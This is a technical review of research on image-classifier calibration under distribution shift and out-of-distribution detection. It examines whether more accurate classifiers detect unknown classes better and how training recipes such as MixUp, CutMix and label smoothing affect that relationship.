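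Roschewitz and colleagues added outliers to the calibration set, the held-out data used to choose the temperature. The outliers were photographs of textures, about one for every ten ordinary examples, and each was given a target probability of 1/C for each of the C classes. This improved calibration under shift for single classifiers on all eight tasks, even though textures are unrelated to mammograms or chest X-rays.

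The formula for the training loss suggests why. For an outlier with these equal targets, the loss at temperature T is

loss = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T) − z̄/T

where z̄ is the average of its logits. Unless all the logits are equal, this loss keeps falling as T rises, because a higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. Each outlier therefore pulls the chosen temperature upwards, which lowers the classifier's confidence on all inputs. Since shifted data usually make classifiers overconfident, a general reduction in confidence helps. On this account the outliers don't need to resemble the shifted data, and Roschewitz and colleagues indeed found benefits whether the textures were close to the task's own images or far from them.

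Ensembles did not show this benefit. Adding textures often worsened their calibration under shift, and worsened it more on ID data. Averaging the members' predictions had already lowered confidence, and the higher temperature probably lowered it too far.

### Why better calibration under shift can cost ID calibration

On five of the eight tasks, Roschewitz and colleagues found that for classifiers trained from scratch, methods with lower ECE under shift tended to have higher ECE on ID data. This trade-off was most noticeable when they added textures to the calibration set.

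For example, logits of 5, 2 and 0 give a confidence of about 95% at a temperature of 1 and 77% at a temperature of 2. Suppose predictions with these logits are right 95% of the time on ID data but only 77% under shift. Calibrating them then takes a temperature of 1 on the ID data and 2 on the shifted data, so no single temperature works for both.

More complicated corrections face the same problem if they use only the logits. Such corrections must give the same confidence to any two inputs with identical logits, even if one comes from a familiar hospital and the other from a new one. This may be why Roschewitz and colleagues found no significant differences between correction methods once all of them had access to the textures.

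Pretraining and ensembling can avoid part of the trade-off because they change the predictions themselves. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, with each member calibrated before averaging, had the best overall calibration on both ID and shifted data. For a single classifier, the choice depends on where its users expect to need reliable confidence values. A hospital that keeps the same scanner has little reason to give up ID calibration, while a developer supplying many hospitals may accept worse ID calibration to get fewer overconfident mistakes on shifted data.

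### Unknown classes in the shift experiments

None of these studies reports how detection AUROC varies with accuracy. Miller et al., Wenzel et al., Teney et al. and Dünkel et al. tested only inputs from known classes, so their results concern labelling under covariate shift. Roschewitz et al. used outliers to adjust confidence, but did not report how well any score separates outliers from known inputs. Testing whether accuracy under shift correlates with detection requires measuring both on the same classifiers.

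Ovadia and colleagues came closest to testing this relationship, because they gave their classifiers inputs from unknown classes as well as shifted data. Most of their digit classifiers were highly confident about pictures of letters. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, they used photographs of house numbers as outliers and plotted the entropy of the predictions, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly over the classes. Temperature scaling gave the house numbers the highest entropy of any method. But a temperature above 1 also raises the entropy of known inputs, so this result alone doesn't show that the house numbers became easier to separate from known inputs.

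Ovadia and colleagues' experiment with text is more informative about near outliers. They trained classifiers on ten topics from a collection of newsgroup messages and tested them on ten other topics from the same collection. The new topics are unknown classes, so the messages they call "shifted" are an example of semantic shift. Only ensembles consistently gave the new topics higher entropy than the known ones. Temperature scaling, which had improved calibration on damaged pictures, did not noticeably increase uncertainty on the new topics.

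They also trained classifiers on genetic sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture of sequences from those classes and 60 unknown ones. Ensembles did best again, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct. The errors include every confident prediction on an unknown class, as well as confident mistakes on known ones. The percentage also depends on how many unknown sequences are in the mixture, so it can't be converted into a detection AUROC.

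## Evidence that more accurate classifiers detect outliers better

Another group of studies tests whether classifiers with higher ID accuracy are better at detecting inputs from unknown classes. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known case that they are. Open-set recognition means labelling inputs from known classes and detecting inputs from unknown ones, so it includes detection under semantic shift.

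Vaze and colleagues found that ID accuracy and detection AUROC rose together. The opposite was also plausible, because a network that fits its known classes very closely could learn features that are useful only for those classes, and an unknown object might then look like one of them. All accuracies below are ID accuracies except those on the ImageNet-A dataset.

### Calibration as an explanation

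Vaze and colleagues explain the relationship partly through calibration. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is lowest when a classifier's probabilities match the true ones. With unlimited training data, a classifier that minimises this loss is perfectly calibrated. Real training data are limited, but a classifier with fewer test errors may be closer to this ideal. Its low confidence would then more reliably identify inputs it is likely to misclassify, including inputs from unknown classes.

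The inference from accuracy to calibration is doubtful, since Galil and colleagues found almost no correlation between ID accuracy and ECE across their ImageNet classifiers. The inference from calibration to outlier detection is even weaker, because a classifier that is perfectly calibrated on known classes can still give any level of confidence to other inputs, as the imaginary classifier A in the first section showed.

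In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 54%. The training task hadn't required the network to learn how cats differ from dogs. High accuracy therefore can't guarantee good detection, although more accurate classifiers may still detect outliers better in most cases.

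### Longer features for familiar inputs

Vaze and colleagues' other explanation concerns the length of the feature list, meaning its distance from zero when one treats it as a point in space. For an input with features f and correct class c, the training loss is

loss = −w_c·f + log Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·f)

where wⱼ are the weights of class j. Doubling f doubles every logit. Suppose the logits change in this way from 5, 2 and 0 to 10, 4 and 0. If the first class is correct, the loss falls from 0.055 to 0.003. If the second class is correct, the loss rises from 3.05 to 6.00. Training therefore favours long features for inputs that the network classifies correctly and short ones for inputs that it tends to get wrong.

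Vaze and colleagues trained a small network on six CIFAR-10 classes and kept the other four as unknowns. At the start of training, the feature vectors of all test images had similar lengths. As training went on, those of known classes grew much longer than those of unknown classes. The researchers suggest that stronger classifiers push the features of known classes further from zero, while those of unknown classes stay closer to it because the network's predictions for them are uncertain.

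This is why they recommend the maximum logit over MSP. In the example above, doubling the features doubles the maximum logit from 5 to 10 but raises the confidence only from 94.6% to 99.7%. Feature length alone also worked well as a detection score. The experiment gives a plausible mechanism, but it followed one kind of network through training on one dataset, so it doesn't show that the gap in length is wider in every more accurate network.

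### The correlations that Vaze and colleagues found

Vaze and colleagues report Pearson correlations, which, unlike Spearman's, measure how closely points follow a straight line.

| Known classes | Main difference between the results | Correlation of ID accuracy with AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Five small benchmarks | Dataset and training method | 0.95 |
| TinyImageNet, 20 classes at a time | Training settings | 0.93 |
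| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as outliers | Four ResNets | 0.97 |
| ImageNet, hard outliers | Architecture | 0.88 |
| ImageNet, easy outliers | Architecture | 0.63 |
| ImageNet, hard outliers | ResNets only | 0.99 |
| ImageNet, easy outliers | ResNets only | 1.00 |

The correlation of 0.95 is less impressive than it looks, because most of the variation is probably between datasets. It comes from three training methods applied to the same small network on handwritten digits, house numbers, two versions of CIFAR-10, and TinyImageNet (a reduced form of ImageNet). Earlier published AUROCs for MSP with this kind of network ranged from 57.7% on TinyImageNet to 97.8% on digits. An easy dataset raises both accuracy and AUROC for almost any classifier, so the two would correlate even if accuracy didn't help in choosing a classifier for a particular dataset.

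Vaze and colleagues avoided this problem in their TinyImageNet experiment by keeping the data and the network fixed while they improved the training step by step. They used the maximum logit as the detection score.

| Training | ID accuracy | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 passes through the data | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 200 passes, with a better learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Stronger data augmentation | 79.8% | 76.6% |
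| 600 passes | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Learning-rate warm-up and label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 85.3% | 84.0% |

Accuracy and AUROC both rose at every step shown, but not in proportion. The first improvement added 13.4 points of accuracy and 5.2 points of AUROC, while warm-up and label smoothing added only 1.7 points of accuracy but 4.8 points of AUROC. These changes must have affected detection in ways other than through accuracy. A series of improvements that build on one another can also easily produce a high correlation, because both quantities keep rising.

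In their ImageNet experiment, Vaze and colleagues drew outliers from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that contains ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They measured how far each remaining class is from the known ones in a tree of word meanings, then built an easy set from 1,000 distant classes and a hard set from 1,000 close ones. They don't name the detection score for this experiment. Accuracy and outlier detection were almost perfectly correlated among ResNets, which differ mainly in size, but less so across architectures. A vision transformer didn't fit the trend, and the researchers note that its pretraining had included the supposedly unknown classes.

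They also noticed that the trend on the small datasets was less clear at very high accuracies. This may be because AUROC is then close to 100% and has little room to vary, but they accept that the relationship itself may weaken.

Vaze and colleagues' strongest practical support for their claim comes from comparing detection methods. With better training and the maximum logit, an ordinary classifier had an average AUROC 15.6 points above the published MSP baseline on six benchmarks, and it beat the best specialised methods on four of them. They then gave the same training improvements to a leading specialised method, which learns what does not belong to each class. The two methods' average AUROCs differed by only 0.03 points. Much of the apparent progress in detection had therefore come from comparing new methods with badly trained classifiers. For example, the published baseline for TinyImageNet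 came from networks trained for only 30 epochs.

### A benchmark for 525 classifiers

Vaze and colleagues' ImageNet experiment covered a few model families. Galil and colleagues tested 525 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. They also drew their outliers from ImageNet-21K, but selected them separately for each classifier, at eleven levels of difficulty.

They first removed the 1,000 known classes and any broader or narrower versions of them. "Bear" had to go, for instance, because "brown bear" is a known class. They also removed duplicates and objects that usually appear together with a known one, such as pool tables with pool balls. From each remaining class with at least 200 images they took 150 for estimating difficulty and 50 for testing. They then did the following for each classifier:

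1. They computed the classifier's average confidence on the 150 estimation images of each unknown class. High confidence means that the class is hard for this classifier to detect.
2. They sorted the unknown classes from lowest to highest average confidence.
3. They slid a window of 1,000 classes along the sorted list. The first group contains the classes ranked 1 to 1,000, the next those ranked 2 to 1,001, and so on.
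4. They chose eleven evenly spaced groups, from the easiest (level 0) through the median (level 5) to the hardest (level 10).
5. They calculated the AUROC for each level, using the 50,000 test images of its classes as outliers and ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as known inputs.

When the maximum softmax probability (MSP) was the score, in-distribution accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.65 with AUROC averaged over the levels. The correlation was between 0.6 and 0.73 at each level from 0 to 8. Accuracy predicted detection performance better than the number of parameters, the input image size or the number of features did. It was much less predictive at levels 9 and 10, and detection at level 10 was close to chance.

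A correlation across 525 classifiers is better evidence than one across a few networks, and most architecture families followed the same trend, though many have too few members for reliable conclusions. The classifiers also differ in architecture, training recipe and pretraining data, so we can't infer from the correlation whether raising one network's accuracy would make it better at detecting outliers.

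### Why the correlation falls among the most accurate classifiers

When Galil and colleagues kept only the most accurate fifth of the classifiers, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC fell to between 0.34 and 0.43. A correlation usually shrinks over a narrower range of values, even if the underlying relationship stays the same, so this drop doesn't necessarily mean that the relationship is weaker among the most accurate classifiers.

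Researchers who study entrance exams call this range restriction. Exam scores predict later marks less well among admitted students than they would among all applicants, because admitted students all scored fairly high. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* cites the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an exam by how well it ranks the people it has already selected.

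*A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* describes the simplest case, in which selection uses the predictor itself. Here the predictor is accuracy. If r is the correlation in the whole group, the standard formula for the correlation in the selected group is

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the standard deviation of the predictor in the selected group divided by its standard deviation in the whole group. The smaller this ratio, the more the correlation shrinks, as *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* explains for tests of job applicants.

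For the top fifth of a normal distribution, u is about 0.47. The formula then reduces a correlation of 0.65 to 0.37, and the ends of the range, 0.6 and 0.73, to about 0.33 and 0.45. Galil and colleagues observed 0.34 to 0.43, so the narrower range of accuracies could explain almost all of the fall. The calculation is approximate, because it treats Spearman correlations as Pearson ones and assumes that accuracy and AUROC are jointly normal. Still, the lower correlation is not evidence that the relationship is different among the best classifiers.

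The lower correlation still matters when choosing among strong classifiers. Under the same normal assumption, a Spearman correlation of 0.65 means that the more accurate of two randomly chosen classifiers is also the better detector about 73% of the time. With correlations of 0.34 to 0.43, this falls to 62% to 65%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

Galil and colleagues found that ID ranking ability, the AUROC for separating a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones, predicted detection better than accuracy did in this top group. Its correlation with detection was 0.4 to 0.5 across all the classifiers, but 0.54 to 0.77 among the most accurate fifth. Part of this rise may also come from the selection. Among classifiers of similar accuracy, accuracy explains less of the variation in detection, so other influences explain a larger share. If ID ranking ability were unrelated to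 accuracy, the same normal model would predict a rise in its correlation to about 0.49 to 0.61. The higher observed values suggest that ID ranking ability may be especially informative among accurate classifiers.

That assumption is a simplification. In their companion study, Galil and colleagues found that in-distribution ranking ability improved with size and accuracy in the DLA architecture family but got worse as networks in the XCiT family grew.

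### Does each classifier face a fair test?

Galil and colleagues choose the outliers separately for each classifier, so two classifiers at the same level may face different classes. Most unknown classes appeared at each of the eleven levels for at least one classifier. A classifier's AUROC at level 5 therefore measures how well it detects outliers that are of median difficulty for that classifier. A higher AUROC than another classifier's doesn't by itself mean that it would do better on the same images.

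Galil and colleagues reply that difficulty should be specific to the classifier, just as a fair comparison of a fish and a monkey on what each finds hardest would make the fish climb and the monkey swim. They also give a short proof for level 10. Let Z be the hardest classes for classifier A and K the hardest for classifier B, and suppose that A has the higher AUROC at this level:

AUROC(A, Z) > AUROC(B, K)

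Since Z is the hardest group for A, A must do at least as well on K:

AUROC(A, K) ≥ AUROC(A, Z) > AUROC(B, K)

So A is better than B on the same classes K. A similar argument works for level 0, where the classifier with the higher AUROC is better on its own easiest classes.

The proof doesn't establish which classifier is better on Z. Suppose A has an AUROC of 60% on Z and 90% on K, while B has 90% on Z and 55% on K. A does better at level 10 and on K, but B is far better on Z. The proof also requires the classes with the highest average confidence to have the lowest AUROC. They may not, because AUROC depends on the whole distribution of scores. If every known input scores 0.6, outliers that all score 0.5 give an AUROC of 100%. Outliers split equally between 0.01 and 0.99 have the same average but give an AUROC of 50%.

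There is no corresponding proof for levels 1 to 9, but the objection applies less to the correlation of 0.65 than to the results for single levels. The AUROC for a mixture of outlier groups is the average of the groups' AUROCs, weighted by group size. The eleven groups are evenly spaced along each classifier's sorted list, so their average AUROC should be close to the AUROC for the whole pool of unknown classes, and that pool is the same for every classifier. The ranking of the classifiers also changed little between neighbouring levels. The ranking at level 5 correlated at 0.88 or higher with the ranking at every level from 1 to 9, but at only 0.58 with the ranking at level 10.

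### ImageNet-O and the networks it was meant to fool

Galil and colleagues built separate tests because they objected to ImageNet-O, an earlier set of difficult outliers. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) created ImageNet-O from a larger ImageNet collection. They deleted the 1,000 known classes, kept images to which a ResNet-50 gave high confidence, and then selected 2,000 clear ones by hand. The test's known inputs come from 200 ImageNet classes.

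Such a selection picks up some images that are hard for many networks and others that are hard only for this ResNet-50. Galil and colleagues found that every other classifier in their collection did better than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-O, and many did quite well. The collection includes networks less accurate than ResNet-50, so ResNet-50's last place reflects how the dataset was made. ImageNet-O is also tied to MSP and has only one level of difficulty.

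Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise that their images also fool networks that were not used to select them. They measure detection by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which summarises the share of flagged inputs that are outliers across different thresholds. Random guessing gives an AUPR of 16.67%, because one input in six is an outlier. The table also includes a form of accuracy under shift, measured on ImageNet-A, a companion set of 7,500 images that belong to known classes but that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong.

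| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | Detection AUPR on ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.2% | 16.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% | 18.0% |
| Res2Net-50 | 14.6% | 19.5% |
| DeiT-small | 19.0% | 20.9% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% | 23.9% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% | 24.8% |

Even the best of these detection values is far below 100%, so the images are hard for more than one network. But the bias that Galil and colleagues describe makes the matching order of the two columns difficult to interpret. Hendrycks and colleagues used ResNet-50 to select both datasets, so a network could score better than ResNet-50 on both just by making different mistakes. Pretraining can also make the two orders differ. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K had an accuracy of only 11.4% on ImageNet-A but an AUPR of 21.9% on ImageNet-O, whose images overlap with its pretraining data.

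### Known objects among the outliers

All of these ImageNet tests contain pictures that are not outliers. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023, *In or Out?*) checked 400 random images from each of several outlier collections for objects from the 1,000 known classes. Excluding unclear cases, they found such objects in 41.6% of Vaze and colleagues' hard outliers, 53.4% of their easy ones, 38.2% of Galil and colleagues' outliers and 20.2% of ImageNet-O. Some outlier classes overlapped with known ones, such as "orange tree" with "orange". In other pictures, a known object was in the background.

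These mistakes put accurate classifiers at a disadvantage. One picture shows a flying fox, an animal outside the training classes, with oranges behind it. A vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges, which counted as a failure to detect an outlier. A weaker ResNet-50 mislabelled the picture "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a success. Removing these mistakes would probably strengthen the correlation between accuracy and detection, so they can't explain why Vaze and colleagues and Galil and colleagues found a positive one.

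Bitterwolf and colleagues made a cleaner test, NINCO, with 5,879 images from 64 unknown classes, and checked every image themselves. They evaluated 26 networks by FPR95, here the share of outliers mistaken for known classes. With MSP, the average FPR95 fell roughly linearly as accuracy rose. When they instead used the best-performing detection score for each network, this relationship disappeared. Networks trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes then performed about equally well, regardless of their accuracy.

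This limits what the large correlations establish, since Galil and colleagues' main results also use MSP. More accurate classifiers may have more useful confidence values without having features that separate outliers any better. Switching from MSP to another output-based score can also affect classifiers differently. Vaze and colleagues recommend the maximum logit, but Galil and colleagues found that it worsened detection for most of their classifiers and greatly improved it for some vision transformers.

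### More scatter above 75% accuracy

Li and colleagues plotted MSP's AUROC against ImageNet accuracy for 54 networks from nine types of architecture. They modeled this on Miller and colleagues' lines for accuracy under shift, but used unknown classes instead of covariate shift. The outliers were photographs of textures and images from ImageNet-OOD, a subset of ImageNet-21K chosen to avoid overlap in meaning with the known classes.

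The relationship between accuracy and AUROC was close to linear at low and medium accuracies. On ImageNet-OOD, networks of similar accuracy could have quite different AUROCs once accuracy reached about 75%. Some of this variation was to be expected, because other factors matter more when networks differ little in accuracy. Li and colleagues identify pretraining data as one of these factors. The best vision transformers and ConvNeXt networks, which had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, had much higher AUROCs than other strong networks with nearly the same accuracy.

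Those networks had already seen the classes that ImageNet-OOD treats as unknown, which may have given them an unfair advantage. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this on NINCO by comparing a network with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining. Pretraining did not improve detection noticeably more or less for outlier classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K than for other classes, so a wider range of features may matter more than having seen the particular classes. However, pretraining on more data did not always help. Several networks in their comparison with other kinds of pretraining, including CLIP's, were among the most accurate but detected outliers surprisingly badly.

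One complication besides pretraining is that, across training recipes, Krumpl and colleagues found that detection first improves and then worsens as accuracy increases. They also examined an earlier suggestion that errors on known classes produce part of the positive correlation between accuracy and detection.

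## How the training recipe weakens or reverses the relationship

A newer classifier is often larger than an older one and has a different architecture and a newer training recipe. If it also detects outliers better, any of these differences could be the reason. Krumpl et al. argue that this confound affects the positive correlations that Vaze et al. and Galil et al. found across architectures.

For an example of the confound, suppose a small network has 70% accuracy and a detection AUROC of 80%, while a large one has 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 90%. A new recipe raises each network's accuracy by 3 points and lowers its AUROC by 3 points. Across the four networks, accuracy and AUROC have a Spearman correlation of 0.6, even though the new recipe made detection worse at both sizes.

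Krumpl and colleagues therefore kept the architecture and training data fixed, using only ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. Most of the networks came from the collection used in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024). That paper also argues for using a single architecture, because even a different activation function can change a network's behaviour drastically. In this section, accuracy means ID accuracy unless stated otherwise.

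### Fifty-six recipes for one architecture

| Type of recipe | Networks | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | None |
| Adversarial training | 15 | Training images contain small alterations chosen to mislead the network |
| Data augmentation | 22 | Training images are distorted, restyled or combined |
| Contrastive learning | 7 | The network learns features by comparing images, and its last layer learns the classes afterwards |
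| Improved recipes | 10 | Newer schedules, augmentations and regularisation work together |
| Frozen filters | 1 | The spatial filters keep their random starting weights |

None of the networks had training data from outside ImageNet, and nobody had optimised them for detection. Krumpl and colleagues tested each one with 21 detectors, including the five scores from the first section, on eight outlier sets in four categories:

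- near: Vaze and colleagues' hard outliers, and NINCO
- far: wildlife photographs, textures and a varied collection of other photographs
- extreme: handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing
- synthetic: artificial images that imitate faults such as a failed sensor.

Many detectors have settings, which their inventors usually chose for networks trained with the original recipe. Krumpl and colleagues retuned these settings for every network, using held-out known inputs and outliers. This makes the comparison between recipes fairer, but someone deploying a classifier may have no suitable outliers for tuning.

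### A rise followed by a weak fall

Krumpl and colleagues split the collection at 76.19% accuracy, the accuracy of the network with the original recipe, and calculated Spearman correlations over the pooled results of all detectors. The last column of the table instead uses one average AUROC per network, calculated from the averages they list.

| Networks | Correlation, pooled results | Correlation, network averages |
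|---|---|---|
| Up to 76.19% accuracy | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| From 76.19% upwards | −0.082 | −0.58 |
| All 56 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

A correlation of −0.082 is close to zero, and its p-value is far below 0.001 because so many results were pooled. The 27 networks in the upper group provide 27 × 21 × 4 = 2,268 results even if each outlier category counts only once, and with that many results a correlation of 0.07 would have a p-value below 0.001. The usual calculation also treats the results as independent, but all the results for one network share the same accuracy.

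Averaging each network's results first makes the decline much clearer, because it removes the large differences between detectors and between outlier sets. But the correlation of −0.58 is based on only 27 networks. Ten of them use recipes from two software libraries, timm and TorchVision, and those recipes share many ingredients. Accuracy also varies by less than 5 points in this group, compared with more than 21 in the lower group. A narrow range can weaken a correlation, but it wouldn't normally turn a positive one negative.

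Adversarial training produces most of the rise. Its strength depends on a budget that limits how much each image may be altered. Under one measure of alteration, raising the budget from 0 to 5 lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 56.2% and average AUROC from 88.9% to 74.5%. The correlation between accuracy and average AUROC is 0.96 among the 15 adversarially trained networks. Among the other 15 networks up to the baseline, it is only 0.42, which could easily be chance in so small a group. The rise is therefore mainly evidence that strong adversarial training harms both accuracy and detection.

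The fall isn't a steady cost of higher accuracy either, as individual recipes show:

| Recipe | ID accuracy | ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 3.6% | 89.1% |
| RegMixup | 76.7% | 2.9% | 88.1% |
| AutoAugment | 77.5% | 2.7% | 89.5% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 20.4% | 84.1% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 1.9% | 89.7% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 18.8% | 79.7% |
| timm A2 | 79.9% | 8.8% | 86.7% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 41.3% | 74.3% |

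AutoAugment and AugMix, which distort individual images, improved accuracy without harming detection. MixUp and CutMix, which combine images, improved accuracy but made detection clearly worse. When Krumpl and colleagues calculated the pooled correlation within each large group of recipes, they found a significant correlation only for adversarial training. The fall in detection performance comes mostly from the kinds of recipe found at the top of the accuracy range.

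The known objects in Vaze and colleagues' hard outliers can't explain the rise and fall, because Krumpl and colleagues found the same pattern in all four categories. These include handwritten digits, which have no ImageNet object in the background.

### How combined images affect the logits

MixUp blends two training images xᵢ and xⱼ, and their labels yᵢ and yⱼ, in the same proportion λ:

x = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ
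y = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

An image blended from 70% dog and 30% car has a target of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "car". The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match these targets, which requires the two logits to differ by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With an ordinary label, the target for "dog" is 1, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between the dog logit and the others grows. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and splits the label by area, so it also penalises very large gaps. Label smoothing penalises them for unmixed images.

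Krumpl and colleagues examined the consequences in four networks. TorchVision 2 combines MixUp and CutMix with label smoothing, stronger augmentation and averaging of the network's weights over time. The table gives feature measurements on ImageNet test images, relative to TorchVision 2, and error rates for separating these images from the wildlife photographs.

| | Original | MixUp | CutMix | TorchVision 2 |
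|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance of the features | 4.20 | 2.39 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| Average feature length | 2.91 | 2.22 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| FPR95 with the maximum logit | 30.6% | 57.7% | 70.9% | 77.5% |
| FPR95 with ReAct | 16.8% | 40.5% | 58.5% | 88.6% |

Vaze and colleagues expected more accurate classifiers to produce longer feature vectors for known inputs, but here the more accurate networks produce shorter ones. These networks' top logits also span a narrower range, and the logits of known and unknown inputs overlap more.

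Shrinking all features equally would not affect detection by feature length, since dividing every feature by three would leave the ranking of inputs unchanged. Detection depends on the gap in length between known inputs and outliers relative to the variation within each group. From the original recipe to TorchVision 2, the average feature length of known inputs fell by about two thirds but its standard deviation fell by only a quarter, so the lengths became more than twice as variable relative to their average.

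"Compression" describes the changes with MixUp and CutMix better than those in TorchVision 2. Krumpl and colleagues also estimated how many independent directions the features effectively use. This number fell with MixUp and CutMix but was about twice the original value in TorchVision 2, where far more individual features were close to zero. The results from the four networks make the explanation plausible, but Krumpl and colleagues did not test it by changing only the features.

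### MixUp with and without whole images

Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) come closer to isolating the cause in *RegMixup*. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 in three ways, including ordinary MixUp and RegMixup. Ordinary MixUp trains the network almost entirely on blended images, so the network learns to spread its probabilities across classes for nearly every input. RegMixup adds the usual loss on unblended images to the loss on blended ones.

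| Training | ID accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% | 76.6% | 88.6% | 96.0% | 86.4% |
| MixUp | 97.0% | 81.7% | 83.2% | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| RegMixup | 97.5% | 83.1% | 89.6% | 96.7% | 90.2% |

MixUp raised both kinds of accuracy but worsened detection on all three outlier sets. Adding unmixed images back to training, as RegMixup does, removed the harm to detection and kept the accuracy gain. This is consistent with Krumpl and colleagues' ImageNet results, where average AUROC was 4 points higher with RegMixup than with MixUp, though accuracy was slightly lower.

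An earlier paper, *On Mixup Training* (2019), is more favourable to MixUp and reports that it reduces overconfidence on unknown classes and random noise. MixUp can do this and still make detection worse. If confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.6 on outliers and from 0.95 to 0.6 on known inputs, the classifier is less overconfident on outliers, but its confidence no longer separates them from known inputs.

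The evidence on CutMix conflicts more directly. In the original paper, *CutMix* (2019), networks trained with it detected outliers, especially random noise, better than ordinarily trained networks did, while MixUp made detection worse. Krumpl and colleagues, who found harm on ImageNet, used a different architecture and different outlier sets, so CutMix may not harm detection in every setting.

### Label smoothing

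No network in the collection differs from another only in label smoothing, so it is unknown how much of TorchVision 2's poor detection is due to label smoothing. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) varied only label smoothing, in a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. However, it studied whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, not whether it reveals unknown classes.

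They compared the gradients of the smoothed and ordinary losses, which determine how training changes the logits. With smoothing strength α and K classes, smoothing adds a downward push on the top logit of

α × (1 − P(error) − 1/K)

where P(error) is the true probability that the prediction is wrong. For α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the push is about 0.095 when this probability is 5% and about 0.050 when it is 50%. Smoothing therefore holds back the top logit most when the answer is likely to be right, which blurs the difference between reliable and unreliable predictions.

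The effect was large when Xia and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs combined with sketches of the same classes, a covariate shift. Of the model's 9,088 most confident answers, the top tenth, 168 were wrong after ordinary training and 905 were wrong after label smoothing with α = 0.3, even though smoothing reduced the error rate over all the images.

The same result may not hold for unknown classes. In Vaze and colleagues' TinyImageNet experiment, detection improved when they added label smoothing together with a learning-rate warm-up. Either change could be responsible, but label smoothing doesn't ruin detection in every recipe.

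### Detectors that depend on the original recipe

The decline at high accuracy was pronounced for ReAct and SCALE but negligible for GRAM and GEN. Krumpl and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the detectors' different assumptions about the features.

In ordinarily trained networks, known inputs produce nearly the same average activation in every unit of the second-to-last layer, while outliers produce lower but more uneven activations. ReAct relies on this pattern. It caps activations at a threshold before calculating energy, which removes the spikes that would otherwise give some outliers large logits and hardly affects known inputs. The pattern gradually changes with MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2, so capping separates the two groups less well. With TorchVision 2, ReAct had a higher error rate than the plain maximum logit.

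SCALE also uses the largest activations, but to decide how much to enlarge an input's features before calculating energy. Its advantage depends on these activations carrying different information for known inputs and outliers. Despite its sensitivity, SCALE had the best average rank of the 21 detectors across all 56 networks (5.15), so a detector can be a good choice for most recipes and still fail on one.

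GRAM measures how features vary together at several depths of the network and compares this with the pattern in training images. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that such statistics depend less on the absolute size of the activations. GRAM's AUROC averaged only 1.7 points lower than with the original recipe. Its average rank was 6.54, and its results varied less than SCALE's. The earlier layers may also help detect simple outliers such as digits, because the last layer may have discarded the relevant information.

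GEN's stability is harder to explain. GEN calculates a kind of entropy from the classifier's highest probabilities, so overlapping outputs should hurt it as they do MSP. Krumpl and colleagues give no reason specific to GEN, but its stability might come partly from tuning it with known outliers. For each network, they chose among 42 combinations of settings for GEN but only seven for SCALE and six for ReAct, while MSP has no settings to tune.

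### Where the variation comes from

Krumpl and colleagues compared these influences using an analysis of variance, which divides the total variation in AUROC among its possible sources. One possible source is an interaction, the part that two factors produce only in combination. The error rates above show an interaction between detector and training recipe. ReAct does better than the maximum logit with the original recipe but worse with TorchVision 2, so neither detector is better in general.

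| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Outlier category | 34.22% |
| Network and detector in combination | 21.05% |
| Network alone | 9.69% |
| Detector alone | 7.08% |
| Detector and outlier category in combination | 5.30% |
| Network and outlier category in combination | 3.39% |
| All three in combination | 8.66% |
| Unexplained | 10.62% |

The type of outlier matters most, mainly because near outliers are difficult for nearly every detector. When Krumpl and colleagues excluded them, the share of variation due to outlier category fell to about 7%, and the share due to the interaction between network and detector rose to about a third.

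Each network has only one accuracy value, so accuracy can only account for differences between network averages, which make up 9.69% of the variance in the results. Even if accuracy determined those averages perfectly, an ordinary (Pearson) correlation over the pooled results of all 56 networks could not exceed √0.0969, or about 0.31. This is another reason to look at network averages as well as pooled correlations.

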